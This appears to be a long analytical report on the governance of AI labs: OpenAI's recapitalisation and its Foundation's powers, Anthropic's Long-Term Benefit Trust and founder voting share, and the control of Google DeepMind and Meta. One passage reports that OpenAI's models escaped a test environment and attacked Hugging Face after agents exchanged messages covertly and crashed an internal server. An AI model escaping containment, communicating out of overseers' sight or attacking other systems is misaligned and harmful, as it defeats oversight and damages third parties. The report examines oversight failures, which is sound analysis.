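Three of the four directors who had dismissed Altman left the board. A law firm's review later concluded that the directors had acted because they had lost trust in him, not because of concerns about product safety. The episode is therefore weak evidence of what would have happened if the board had tried to stop a dangerous release. A board with a clear, public safety reason might have kept more of the staff on its side, but the same partner would still have been able to hire them.

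### Investors ask for ordinary shares

OpenAI's next large investors wanted it to change its structure. In October 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion. Mint reports that the money would become debt unless OpenAI converted to a more conventional company with uncapped shares. SoftBank's 2025 investment had a similar condition, which could have reduced a $40 billion round to $20 billion.

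These investors could not outvote the nonprofit's board, but they could make it expensive for the board to keep the old structure. If the board had done so, OpenAI would have owed $6.6 billion and lost up to $20 billion in new funding.

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation that would run the business without the nonprofit's control. The nonprofit would hold a minority stake and spend its money on health care, education and science.

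A state attorney general can intervene in such a plan because a charity's assets have to serve its purpose, and somebody has to represent the people meant to benefit. In Delaware, the attorney general represents them. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) points out that OpenAI's beneficiaries are all of humanity. Attorney General Kathy Jennings opened a review in October 2024 and worked with California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, who supervises charitable assets held in his state.

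Critics urged both of them to act. Not For Private Gain, a campaign led by former OpenAI employee Page Hedley and lawyers from two advocacy groups, published *An Open Letter* in April 2025. The campaign argued mainly that OpenAI's purpose is to make sure AGI benefits everyone, whoever builds it, so giving up control over how AGI is developed would harm the charity even if it received a fair price. Twelve former employees made a similar case in a brief in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

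Other critics focused on the price. A buyer normally pays extra for shares that bring control of a company. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen estimated this premium at $30 billion or more for OpenAI, according to The Markup (2025). He also argued that the nonprofit board had no real authority over the business. If so, it was poorly placed to negotiate a good price.

OpenAI told Bonta in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) that a petition from nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations rested on "serious misconceptions" about its charitable focus. But ten days earlier, after talks with the two attorneys general, it had dropped its plan to end the nonprofit's control.

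### Who owns and who appoints

On 28 October 2025, OpenAI completed the recapitalisation, which replaced the capped profit rights with ordinary shares. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and the business became OpenAI Group PBC. OpenAI's *Our structure* puts the Foundation's stake at 26%, worth about $130 billion, and Microsoft's at roughly 27%. Current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. These figures imply a value of $500 billion for the whole company.

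Fortune (2025) reported that negotiations with Microsoft had been the main obstacle for nearly a year. Microsoft gave up its exclusive position as OpenAI's cloud provider, and OpenAI committed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. The nonprofit lost an important power in the same agreement. Microsoft's rights had previously excluded AGI, so the nonprofit could in principle have decided not to commercialise it, but the agreement ended that exclusion.

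The Foundation controls the company through its Class N shares. (Anthropic's Class N shares carry no vote.) The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI sets out what the Foundation's shares do. The Foundation's board alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them. The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell itself or create most new kinds of share that vote in board elections.

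Only the Foundation can appoint directors, but shareholders can also remove them. The company's certificate of incorporation allows removal by a two-thirds shareholder vote, up to a third of the board in any twelve months, as Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) explains. The Foundation would still choose the replacements. Removal would be hard at first. If each share has one vote and the Foundation votes against removal, holders of about 90% of the other shares must agree, so Microsoft could block it by also voting against. That percentage falls as OpenAI issues shares, to about 78% if the Foundation's stake drops to 15%.

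A more basic weakness is that the two boards have almost the same members. When the recapitalisation closed, seven of the Foundation's eight directors also sat on the company's board. OpenAI says this avoids fragmented governance. It also means that if the company's directors neglected the mission, nearly everyone voting on whether to remove them would be one of those directors.

*Not For Private Gain* suggests another use for the Foundation's powers. Companies often grant special voting rights to protect founders from a takeover, and the *Financial Times* reported in February 2025 that OpenAI was considering them as a defence against Musk, who had offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets. Depending on whom the directors are loyal to, these rights can protect a mission from investors or a management team from everyone else.

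### The rule for safety decisions

Directors of a public benefit corporation must normally balance its mission with shareholders' financial interests and other interests. The attorneys general obtained an exception under which OpenAI's directors may consider only the mission when deciding safety and security issues.

Suppose OpenAI's directors must decide whether to delay a model for three months of further tests, at a cost of $5 billion in sales. A director of an ordinary company could count the lost sales as a reason to release the model, but an OpenAI director is not allowed to, at least if the question is one of safety. There is probably a way around this rule, because a director who believes that OpenAI is more careful than its rivals may conclude that the mission requires it to stay ahead, and that staying ahead requires the $5 billion. The rule does not clearly forbid this reasoning,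 and a court would have trouble telling whether a director sincerely believed it or was using it as an excuse.

The rule also applies only to safety and security. *Not For Private Gain* criticizes the rule for not explicitly covering other decisions in which profit and the mission can conflict, such as lobbying.

A Safety and Security Committee of the Foundation's board oversees these decisions. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, does not sit on the company's board but can attend all its meetings and receives the same information as its directors. The memorandum requires only the chair to stay off the company's board. The committee can require safeguards or halt a release, even if the model's risks are below the thresholds in OpenAI's policies.

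OpenAI has not published the two documents that define the committee's powers. The first is a contract between the Foundation and the company, which the attorneys general can see. In the memorandum, OpenAI promises that this contract will give the committee an "effective approval right" over safety-related actions, but it has not explained publicly which actions it counts as safety-related. The second is a September 2024 board resolution, which the memorandum cites to describe the committee's authority.

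Kolter testified under oath in May 2026 that the committee had twice formally requested delays to models, and that its questions had slowed others. He said nobody had pushed back. His testimony is the best public evidence that the committee uses its powers, but he was describing his own committee, and outsiders don't know when or why it requested the delays.

A far more difficult case came in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Not For Private Gain (2026) identifies several earlier points at which a different decision could have prevented this. In May, OpenAI staff noticed that supposedly isolated agents were exchanging messages. On 27 June they connected suspicious activity to a cyber evaluation but advised that there was no need to stop it. On 4 July the agents crashed an internal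 server, and three days later OpenAI resumed its evaluations.

OpenAI had not released the models involved, so the power to halt a release would not have helped. The committee would have needed to hear about the earlier warnings and to have the time and expertise to interpret them. OpenAI has said the committee will oversee its investigation, but has not disclosed whether anyone told the committee about the warnings before the attack. The committee's members are part-time directors, and *Not For Private Gain* found no public sign that the Foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company.

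### What outsiders can check

Some of the terms are easy to verify from public documents. For others, the public can confirm that a rule exists but not whether anyone follows it.

| Term | What the public can see | What remains private |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation appoints the company's directors | The certificate of incorporation and the names of directors | How the Foundation chooses them |
| Only the mission counts in safety decisions | The clause in the certificate | The reasons behind any particular decision |
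| Committee can halt a release | The power, and Kolter's testimony about two delays | The contract that defines it, and which models it delayed |
| Second Foundation-only director within a year | The appointment and its date | Nothing important |
| Majority of independent directors | Their jobs and some of their investments | How the company's board judged their independence |
| Staff and resources for the Foundation at no charge | Only that the company must provide them | The agreement and what the company has provided |
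| Public report on the mission at least once a year | The report itself | Whatever the company leaves out |
| 21 days' notice to California before major changes | Nothing, unless somebody announces it | The notice and the state's response |

In September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline, OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, as the second Foundation-only director. *OpenAI Report Card*, a one-year review by critics of the company, calls the appointment the bare minimum because nine of the Foundation's eleven directors still sit on both boards. This is a fair criticism of the balance of votes, but Christiano knows the technical subject well, and an informed director with access to the committee's work could have more influence than one vote out of eleven provides.

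The directors' independence is harder to judge. OpenAI lists everyone but Altman as independent. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, which draws on documents from Musk's lawsuit, one of these independent directors, Adam D'Angelo, had a stake in the chip company Cerebras when OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with it, as did Altman and Brockman. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs a company that partners with OpenAI. These ties don't prove that OpenAI got a bad deal or that anyone voted for personal gain. But under the memorandum, the company's own board decides whether such interests compromise a director's judgment, and OpenAI has not disclosed the details of its conflict-of-interest policy.

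The two attorneys general hold almost all the power to enforce these terms. The California memorandum has only two parties, the attorney general and the nonprofit, and disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco. A member of the public who thinks OpenAI has broken the agreement can complain to the attorney general's office but has no rights under it. Neither party can end the agreement without the other's written consent.

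The attorney general can't veto the changes that require notice, but the 21 days give his office time to hire experts at the Foundation's expense and, if necessary, go to court. His office relied on information from OpenAI when it agreed not to object, and it reserved all its rights, so it could presumably reopen the matter if that information turned out to be false.

Enforcement therefore depends on two elected officials and their successors. They have more ways to get information than before. Senior people from the company must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter, and directors from the Foundation twice a year. His office has also announced an investigation into the Hugging Face attack, according to *OpenAI Report Card*. The investigation could establish what the safety committee knew, though the state may not publish everything it learns.

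### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018 and later founded a competitor, xAI. He sued in 2024, claiming that he had given money to a charity and that Altman and others had then betrayed the nonprofit's mission in pursuit of profit. OpenAI replied that Musk had wanted a for-profit company under his own control in 2017, and that he was now trying to slow a rival.

Both accounts of Musk's motives could be right, but neither settles whether OpenAI broke its obligations. Attorneys general normally enforce a charity's duties because donors and the public usually can't. A donor who sues has to show that the charity wronged him in particular, for example by taking his money under a promise it didn't keep, which is a separate question from whether the new structure serves humanity.

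In March 2025 federal judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to block the restructuring while the case went on. The trial, held in California in spring 2026, did not undo the recapitalisation. In September, *Not For Private Gain* found that the Foundation still held its Class N shares and that the company had not amended its certificate.

OpenAI's directors also testified under oath in the case, and the trial produced Kolter's account of the delayed models and much of the evidence about directors' investments. When a lawyer asked whether the nonprofit had staff working on AI safety research, Taylor answered that the company does the research and "ensures safety", and that the nonprofit is a grantmaking organisation. *Not For Private Gain* inferred from this that the directors don't see oversight as part of the Foundation's work. It may be reading too much into an answer about research staff,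 but the Foundation has hired several people to give away money and, as far as the public knows, nobody to help the committee.

### What the Foundation gained and lost

OpenAI's main defence of the recapitalisation is that it gives the nonprofit a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives (Taylor, 2025, *Built to benefit everyone*). A right to profits above a cap pays nothing until the company reaches the cap, which might take decades or never happen. The Foundation can sell shares much sooner, and has announced an initial commitment of $25 billion to health research and to protecting society from AI's risks.

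Bargaining over the terms seems to have helped the nonprofit. In January 2025, press reports put its expected stake at about $30 billion, or 9% to 19% of the company by *Not For Private Gain*'s estimate. The nonprofit ended up with 26%. Its interests in OpenAI were worth about $167 billion by the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026).

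So far it has given away very little of this. It granted about $41 million in 2025, and in March 2026 it pledged at least $1 billion over the following year. *Not For Private Gain* compares the pledge with the 5% of assets that US law requires private foundations to spend each year, which would be about $10 billion for a holding that had grown to nearly $200 billion. The comparison is a little harsh on a new organisation whose wealth is almost all in shares of an unlisted company. But Altman expects OpenAI to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of 2026, and money meant to prepare society for AGI is less useful if it arrives afterwards.

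About $27 billion of the $167 billion consists of rights to further shares, presumably the warrant the Foundation received in the recapitalisation. The warrant gives the Foundation more shares if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, which requires growth of about 17% a year. *Not For Private Gain* raises the concern that this rewards speed when caution might be better. The long period weakens that concern, since a delay of a few months in 2026 should have little effect on the share price in 2040.

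The Foundation's ordinary shares create a more serious conflict of interest. At the end of 2025, a 10% fall in OpenAI's value after a delayed release would have cost the Foundation about $14 billion. The rule on safety decisions arguably stops directors from considering this loss, because the Foundation is itself a shareholder. They are free to consider such losses in all other decisions, where they could easily mistake increasing the grant budget for serving the mission.

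Critics also object that OpenAI has weakened the mission. Its mission statement in a tax form released in November 2025 omits the word "safely", which was in the 2023 statement. The omission matters less than it sounds because the memorandum binds the company to the mission in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, which a tax form can't change. The memorandum also requires the company to publish OpenAI's Charter, a 2018 statement of principles. In the Charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with any other project that values safety and comes close to building AGI first, and to start helping it. But the promise is not in the company's certificate, so probably no one could force OpenAI to keep it.

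In November 2025, *Not For Private Gain* described the overall arrangement as much better than the December 2024 plan but worse than OpenAI's previous structure. That seems right as a description of the nonprofit's legal powers. However, the old structure proved weaker in November 2023 than it had looked on paper, and the attorneys general now have specific promises to enforce.

### New money and the postponed listing

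The recapitalisation removed the obstacle to larger investments. SoftBank completed a $41 billion investment two months later, and OpenAI closed a $122 billion funding round in March 2026. In November, OpenAI raised another $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to Sostav's *Выручка OpenAI в третьем квартале составила $10 млрд*, citing the *Wall Street Journal*. The same article reports that this was the first part of a round that could reach $20 billion.

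The same report puts OpenAI's third-quarter operating loss at $10.9 billion, on revenue of about $10 billion. The $11 billion would cover about three months of losses at that rate. Anthropic nearly broke even that quarter, so OpenAI is likely to need outside money more urgently if it has to delay a model.

On the day of the recapitalisation, Altman called a stock market listing "the most likely path" for OpenAI because it needed capital (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). In July 2026 OpenAI added two chief executives from finance, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of Bank of New York Mellon, to both boards. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Expands Board With Fintech, Banking Leaders Ahead Of Potential IPO* described this as preparation for a listing that might come that year. In September Altman decided against listing OpenAI in 2026.

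A listing would not by itself end the Foundation's control, but selling new shares would reduce its percentage stake and make it easier for other shareholders to remove directors. New investors may also ask for changes to the Class N shares, as earlier investors asked for an end to the profit caps. The Foundation's board would have to consent to any such change and, if the change materially reduced the Foundation's rights, give California 21 days' notice first.

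## Special voting shares and the trust at Anthropic

Anthropic's seven co-founders all worked at OpenAI before starting the company in 2021. Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, wrote most of OpenAI's Charter. In 2023 the founders created the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), a body of trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic, and gave it the power to elect directors, but they did not put a nonprofit in charge of the company.

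The November 2026 listing added a second special power, a single share that gives the founders 50.1% of the votes on most questions that shareholders decide. Press reports describe both the trust and the founders as controlling Anthropic, and in a sense both do. The trust chooses most of the board, with one complication, and the founders decide ordinary shareholder votes, including elections for the other seats. Anthropic says this structure has no direct precedent among public companies, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*.

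### From 2023 to the listing

In July 2023, Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity* described the founders as ceding control of their board to a team of experts who would help keep them ethical. The handover took almost three years. The trust appointed Jay Kreps, the head of the software company Confluent, early on. In April 2026 it appointed Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, and Anthropic announced that directors appointed by the trust now made up a majority. The business ethicist Ewan Kingston gave a qualified yes ("Kinda") to the question of whether the trust really elects a majority, as Anthropic had promised it would by September 2027.

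Four months after that appointment, *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* (Weinberg and Pau, 2026) reported that Anthropic was preparing to give Amodei and his co-founders extra votes to protect them from pressure by outside shareholders. The founders' special share takes no seats away from the trust. But the founders own only about 22% of the ordinary voting shares, so without the special share, the other investors could have outvoted them and chosen the remaining directors.

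### The five classes of share

| Class | Holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and staff | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the total on general matters | Yes |
| F | Founder LLC, a company whose members are the seven founders | 50.1% on general matters | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes the "Class T" directors | No |
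| N | Amazon, Google and other partners, and Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | None, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Limited matters only | No |

The public can buy only Class A shares. Anthropic doesn't expect to pay dividends in the foreseeable future, so buyers profit only if the share price rises. Anthropic told them in its prospectus that they generally could not affect a shareholder vote or an election of directors "regardless of how they vote" (reported in Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*).

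The Class F share has no fixed number of votes. Its weight adjusts so that it always makes up 50.1% of the total. If the Class A shares carry *A* votes, the F share carries

$$F = \frac{0.501}{0.499} \times A \approx 1.004\,A$$

Anthropic had roughly 7.5 billion Class A shares after the listing, so the F share carried about 7.53 billion votes. If Anthropic issued another 2 billion Class A shares, the F share would carry about 9.54 billion. The founders can therefore raise any amount of money from the public without losing their majority. They can also give away or sell nearly all their own shares and keep the majority, because the F share's votes don't depend on their personal wealth.

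Each founder has one vote in Founder LLC, and a majority decides how it uses the share. Libnanews' *Anthropic* reports that some decisions need more than a majority. For the rest, any four of the seven founders can direct 50.1% of the votes, according to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*, but Amodei can't do so alone. The number needed falls if founders leave, and with three left, two would be enough. Benjamin Mann, often called a co-founder, is not a member of Founder LLC and has no vote in it.

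If the founders can't reach a majority, Founder LLC generally splits its votes in the same proportions as the Class A votes. For example, if one founder had left and the other six split three to three on a proposal that 70% of Class A votes supported, Founder LLC would cast 70% of its votes in favour and the proposal would pass. Public shareholders could decide a vote only when the founders are split, and even then the founders' own Class A shares presumably still count. Each founder's Class A shares carry about 1.6% of the total vote, and each founder can vote them freely. If all seven agree, they have about 61% of the total vote, including Founder LLC's votes.

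Class N stock keeps Amazon, Google and the Public Benefit Fund from voting. Management therefore can't use the 846.8 million shares that Anthropic has given the fund, about 5% of the company, as a block of votes in its favor.

According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, employees get Class E votes almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity. Anthropic may have intended to give more say to people who would gain less from a higher share price. Class E shares matter mainly when someone wants to change the protections built into the structure.

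### The seventh board seat

Most reports state that the trust elects a majority of the directors, which means four on a board of seven. La Nación's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* instead reports that the trust elects three directors directly and shareholders elect three. The trust nominates the seventh, but nobody can appoint or remove that director without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders will probably control.

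These accounts are compatible if the seventh seat counts as one of the trust's seats but the trust can't fill it alone. This would fit Anthropic's statement that the trust "generally" has authority to elect and remove Class T directors. Mowshowitz also found that the Class T directors make up a majority but that one of the seats is "trickier". Most likely, the trust puts forward four directors and can install three of them over the founders' objections.

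Anthropic's founders have influence on its nominating committee because of a Nasdaq exemption. Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" because the trust has the power to elect most of the company's board. Controlled companies are exempt from some of the usual governance rules, including the one that requires an independent nominating committee. Anthropic said it would use only that exemption (International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*). KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the company has used it to put Daniela Amodei, its president and Dario Amodei's sister, on the committee.

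Anthropic qualifies for the exemption because the trust can elect a majority of the board, yet the company uses the exemption to seat a founder on the committee that can refuse the trust's fourth director.

### Electing a director the founders want

If the founders support a board candidate who favours faster releases, but the trustees consider that person careless, whether the candidate is elected depends on which seat is open.

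| Open seat | What the founders can do | What the trust can do | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of three elected by shareholders | Elect the candidate with 50.1% of the votes | Nothing, since its share carries no vote here | The founders' candidate joins |
| One of three elected by the trust | Try to persuade the trustees | Elect someone else | The trust's candidate joins |
| The seventh | Refuse the trust's nominees, if they control the committee | Refuse to nominate the founders' candidate | Nobody joins until the two sides agree |

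A disagreement over the seventh seat favours whichever side prefers the status quo. If the sitting director sides with the founders, the founders can keep that director by refusing to approve a removal. If the seat is empty, the other six directors might split three to three, and a proposal to delay a model could fail for lack of a fourth vote. A proposal to release a model could fail the same way if managers needed the board's permission. Managers run the company from day to day, so a deadlocked board probably helps them more than it helps the trust.

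### Removing the chief executive

The trust can't dismiss Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. According to NDTV Profit, the trust has authority only through its choice of directors. The board appoints and dismisses the chief executive, and if all seven directors vote, four must agree.

To remove him, the trustees would first have to persuade the three directors they elect. They can't give these directors orders, because directors owe their duties to the company and have to use their own judgment. The trustees could replace any of the three who disagreed, but even with three reliable votes they would need one more, from the seventh director or one of the three the founders elect. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told La Nación that trustees who disagree with the directors would have to go through the effort of removing them, and "may not be able to remove a majority".

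The founders face much the same limit. Four founders who had lost confidence in Amodei could replace all three shareholder-elected directors, but they would still need a fourth vote to dismiss him, either from the seventh director or from one of the three whom the trust elects. Amodei cannot be dismissed as long as four of the seven directors support him.

Even four votes for a dismissal might not make it last. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023 but let him return after most of the staff threatened to leave. At Anthropic, the remaining founders would still control 50.1% of the general votes after a dismissal and could fill three seats with directors who wanted to reverse it. They also lead much of the company's technical work, with Jared Kaplan as chief science officer and Tom Brown as chief compute officer, so a few resignations could hurt Anthropic badly.

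The trust's power to dismiss a chief executive is therefore most useful when several founders agree with the trustees. It would probably work against a chief executive who had committed fraud, but it is much weaker against seven founders who sincerely believe that a risky release is the right decision. One of the murkier parts of the arrangement, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026), is what would happen if the trustees decided that the founders had lost their devotion to safety.

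### Abolishing the trust's powers

For years, critics worried more about investors than about founders. Anthropic's stockholders could apparently overrule, modify or end the trust, but the company had not published the conditions. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the forum LessWrong, made the best-known version of the complaint. It raised the concern that anyone who read the governing document might immediately conclude that the trust was powerless, though it did not claim to know this. It also objected that Anthropic kept citing the trust as a safeguard without letting outsiders check.

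One reply was that nobody could take away the trust's right to appoint a majority of the board without the trust's approval. Outsiders who hadn't seen the trust agreement had no good way to decide between these claims. If a large enough shareholder vote could end the trust, its independence would have depended on how Amazon, Google and the other investors voted, and on how large a vote was required.

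The share structure in the prospectus makes the fear that outside investors could override the trust less serious. Amazon and Google hold shares that normally have no vote, and Class A shareholders are a permanent minority on general matters. The people best placed to override the trust are now inside the company. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees support them.

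The founders' 50.1% is apparently not enough on its own. The trust's share has its own conditions for amendment, according to Libnanews, and the employees' Class E shares carry votes on certain protections. Anthropic is incorporated in Delaware, where a board normally has to propose a change to the certificate of incorporation before shareholders can vote on it. Unless Anthropic's rules provide another route, the founders would need four directors to propose the change, and the seventh director could again decide the outcome.

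How much protection the employees offer depends on how willing they are to oppose the founders. Those with the most Class E votes have less to lose from a lower share price. Many people also join Anthropic because they care about safety, and might refuse to weaken a body meant to protect it. But they work for the founders and presumably trust them more than they trust a few part-time trustees. Most of OpenAI's staff sided with Altman, so if the trust acted against the founders, it would have to give employees a convincing reason quickly.

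Anthropic also has provisions for the Class T share passing to someone else or ceasing to exist, which it says preserve flexibility if circumstances change. KSL reports that directors would still have to follow the company's public benefit purpose. But that purpose leaves them a great deal of discretion, so it is no substitute for someone who can replace them.

The trust could keep all its formal powers and still have no effect if its trustees always appointed directors the founders liked. It could also have influence that outsiders cannot see, because founders who know that it could replace three directors may consult it before a controversial decision.

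### Who the trustees are and what they know

The trust has five seats, one of which was empty when Anthropic published its prospectus. The chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, and Richard Fontaine runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. The other two trustees joined in the months before Anthropic went public, which left them little time to get to know a complicated company. Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the US Federal Reserve, joined in June 2026, and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who also advises the US government on national security, joined in October.

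The trustees choose one another, according to *the trust*, an anonymous web page whose account is unconfirmed. If so, the founders can't fill the trust with allies whenever they like, but neither shareholders nor the public can replace a trustee who does the job badly. Such a body depends heavily on its first members and whom they thought suitable to succeed them.

Anthropic intends the trustees to have expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. None of the four current trustees is known mainly for work on AI safety. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". The board's safety and risk committee has a similar profile. Its members are Narasimhan, from Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official.

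This criticism is fair but not decisive. The trustees' main task is to choose directors, and experience of running large institutions helps with that. They don't need to know how to build a model, since Anthropic's engineers can explain technical questions. But they have to recognize when an explanation is incomplete, and a trustee who had spent years testing dangerous models would be quicker to ask which tests were missing.

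Anthropic reportedly gives the trustees regular safety briefings. They can also request an outside review of the company's risk reports and approve the reviewers. Public shareholders get much less than this. The power over reviewers may be the most valuable part, because managers choose what to include in their briefings. If the release team skipped a cyberattack test and the briefing didn't mention this, the trustees would have to learn of it from a reviewer or an employee. They could then question the directors, but could not stop the release themselves. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the company's prospectus denies the trust any authority over daily management or strategy.

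### When the founders leave

The founders' special share lasts until Founder LLC has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 consecutive days. A 450-day transition then begins, and when it ends, Anthropic takes back the F share and all the Class E shares without paying for them. The two periods together last about 18 months.

Class A shareholders would then decide general matters and elect the directors whom the founders' votes now elect. The trust's share has no expiry date, so the trust would keep its seats. The board would also split into three groups of similar size, each serving a three-year term. A hostile investor who bought most of the Class A shares would win only the shareholder-elected seats up for election each year, and might need three annual elections to fill them all. American companies have largely abandoned this system because it makes directors slower to respond to shareholders.

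The trust would be considerably stronger after the founders left than it is now. Mowshowitz expects it to run the company at that point, but he expects the founders to leave well after Anthropic thinks AI will have transformed the world. If both predictions are right, the trust's influence over the most dangerous decisions will depend on how well it can restrain the founders while they are still there.

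### Stability and the power to stop things

Anthropic has long presented its arrangement as more stable than OpenAI's. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, worried investors and clients asked Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same could happen at his company. He told them it could not, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*.

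There are good reasons to make dismissal difficult. A lab in chaos may lose the researchers who understand its safeguards, possibly to a less careful rival. A trust that has to act through directors must first explain its concerns to several people, which gives it a chance to discover that it has misunderstood the problem. A slower process also makes it harder for one trustee to use a safety concern as an excuse for a takeover.

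But the investors who wanted this reassurance were asking whether anyone could suddenly interrupt the business, which a safety body sometimes needs to do. If a model began helping people plan attacks, trustees who took two months to replace directors would be too late. The structure is better suited to gradual problems, such as a board that repeatedly shortens safety tests, because the trust can change three directors over time. In an emergency, the trust relies on the founders and managers to stop the model.

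One argument for founder control is that Amodei and his colleagues could refuse a profitable but dangerous contract without worrying that activist investors would replace them. Power is also less concentrated in four people than in one. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* contrasts Anthropic's group with SpaceX, whose listing concentrated control in Elon Musk.

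Some financial evidence suggests that such arrangements don't hurt investors. Since 1980, American technology companies that listed with more than one class of share have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years. Those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points, according to data from the finance professor Jay Ritter that Lichtenberg cites. This doesn't prove that founder control caused the higher returns, since founders of the most promising companies can demand special votes because investors are so eager to buy. The comparison also covers only shareholders' returns, which can be high even when a company harms other people.

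### Insulation from investors

Protecting a lab's leaders from investors removes one source of pressure to take risks, but it doesn't make them accountable to anyone else. The 50.1% protects any decision by at least four founders, whether to delay a model for a year or to release it tomorrow.

Investors sometimes raise the public's concerns, too. Shareholder activists at Meta tried for years to raise children's safety at its annual meetings, and the company resisted. In August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety. It is unclear whether a successful shareholder vote would have changed Meta's products. At Anthropic, a similar proposal would fail unless the founders supported it or disagreed among themselves.

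The trust is supposed to represent humanity's long-term interests, but the public has no say in choosing or removing the trustees. The trust agreement reportedly allows enforcement by the company and by groups of shareholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough. A patient whose hospital lost its computers in an AI-assisted attack, for example, could not enforce it. State attorneys general could bargain on the public's behalf over OpenAI because a charity controlled it. They lack that reason to intervene at Anthropic, which no charity controls.

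Gadinis thinks the listing may do as much for accountability as the special shares. Investors and journalists will ask more questions, and Anthropic will answer some because securities law requires it and others because it wants the market's trust. The prospectus has already made public much of the detail about the founders' votes and the seventh seat. Public shareholders who dislike what it reveals can sell their shares, but the founders will still have 50.1% of the votes.

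## Labs funded by parent companies, donors and governments

Google and Meta pay for their AI labs largely from their own profits. A hedge fund paid for DeepSeek until 2026, and a few smaller developers rely on donations or public money. If outside investors were the main reason AI labs are hard to hold to account, labs without them should do better.

### Google DeepMind

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. The investment firm Founders Fund was an early investor, putting in $1.85 million for a quarter of the company, according to Observer's *Google DeepMind's 3 Founders Are Now Shaping A.I. From Very Different Posts* (2026). Google bought DeepMind in 2014 for about $650 million and became its only shareholder. Google could pay for years of research while DeepMind had no product to sell.

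DeepMind's managers later tried to win back some independence by proposing a partial spinout or a legal structure like those nonprofits use. They thought no single company should control such powerful AI. Google replied that this made no sense given how much it had spent. Alphabet, Google's parent company, ended the talks in April 2021, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021). DeepMind was left with an ethics board made up mostly of Google executives, who were unlikely to overrule their own employer.

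The founders had sold their shares years earlier, so they had little to bargain with except the threat to resign. Anthropic's founders, by contrast, set up their trust while they still controlled the company.

Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind in August 2026. According to Nolan (2026) in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, Hassabis's successor, Koray Kavukcuoglu, is a senior vice president who reports to Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. The lab no longer has its own chief executive. Some of Hassabis's former colleagues had told Reuters that he often put science ahead of making money for Google. A source cited in The Indian Express's *Google AI chief Demis Hassabis becomes Alphabet chief scientist in leadership shakeup* said that senior leaders at Google Cloud welcomed the change and that Gemini, Google's main model, would become more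 product-oriented.

Hassabis said he was changing roles because AGI was close, and Alphabet gave no further explanation. The lab was also months late with a flagship model, which Google later shelved. The change is therefore poor evidence that Alphabet removed a cautious leader for commercial reasons, but it shows that little would stop Alphabet from doing so. Pichai needs no outside trustee's consent and does not have to notify an attorney general. He answers to Alphabet's board. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold most of the votes that elect it.

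Outsiders can check some of DeepMind's finances. Its *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* (2022) includes an independent auditor's report on its British company. But much of that company's revenue came from other parts of Alphabet, which does not publish a budget for the lab as a whole. Financial accounts also cannot show whether anyone skipped a safety test.

Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left in the same reshuffle to co-found a public benefit corporation. He told the *New York Times* that working outside a public company allows decisions that aren't purely in the company's financial interest. Dean was promoting his new company at the time. Alphabet is one of its founding investors and will supply its computing power.

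### Meta

Outside shareholders own most of Meta, but Mark Zuckerberg can outvote all of them combined. NorthStar Asset Management (2026), a shareholder that wants one vote per share, says he has about 61% of the votes and 14% of the economic interest. His Class B shares carry ten votes each, and the Class A shares that the public buys carry one.

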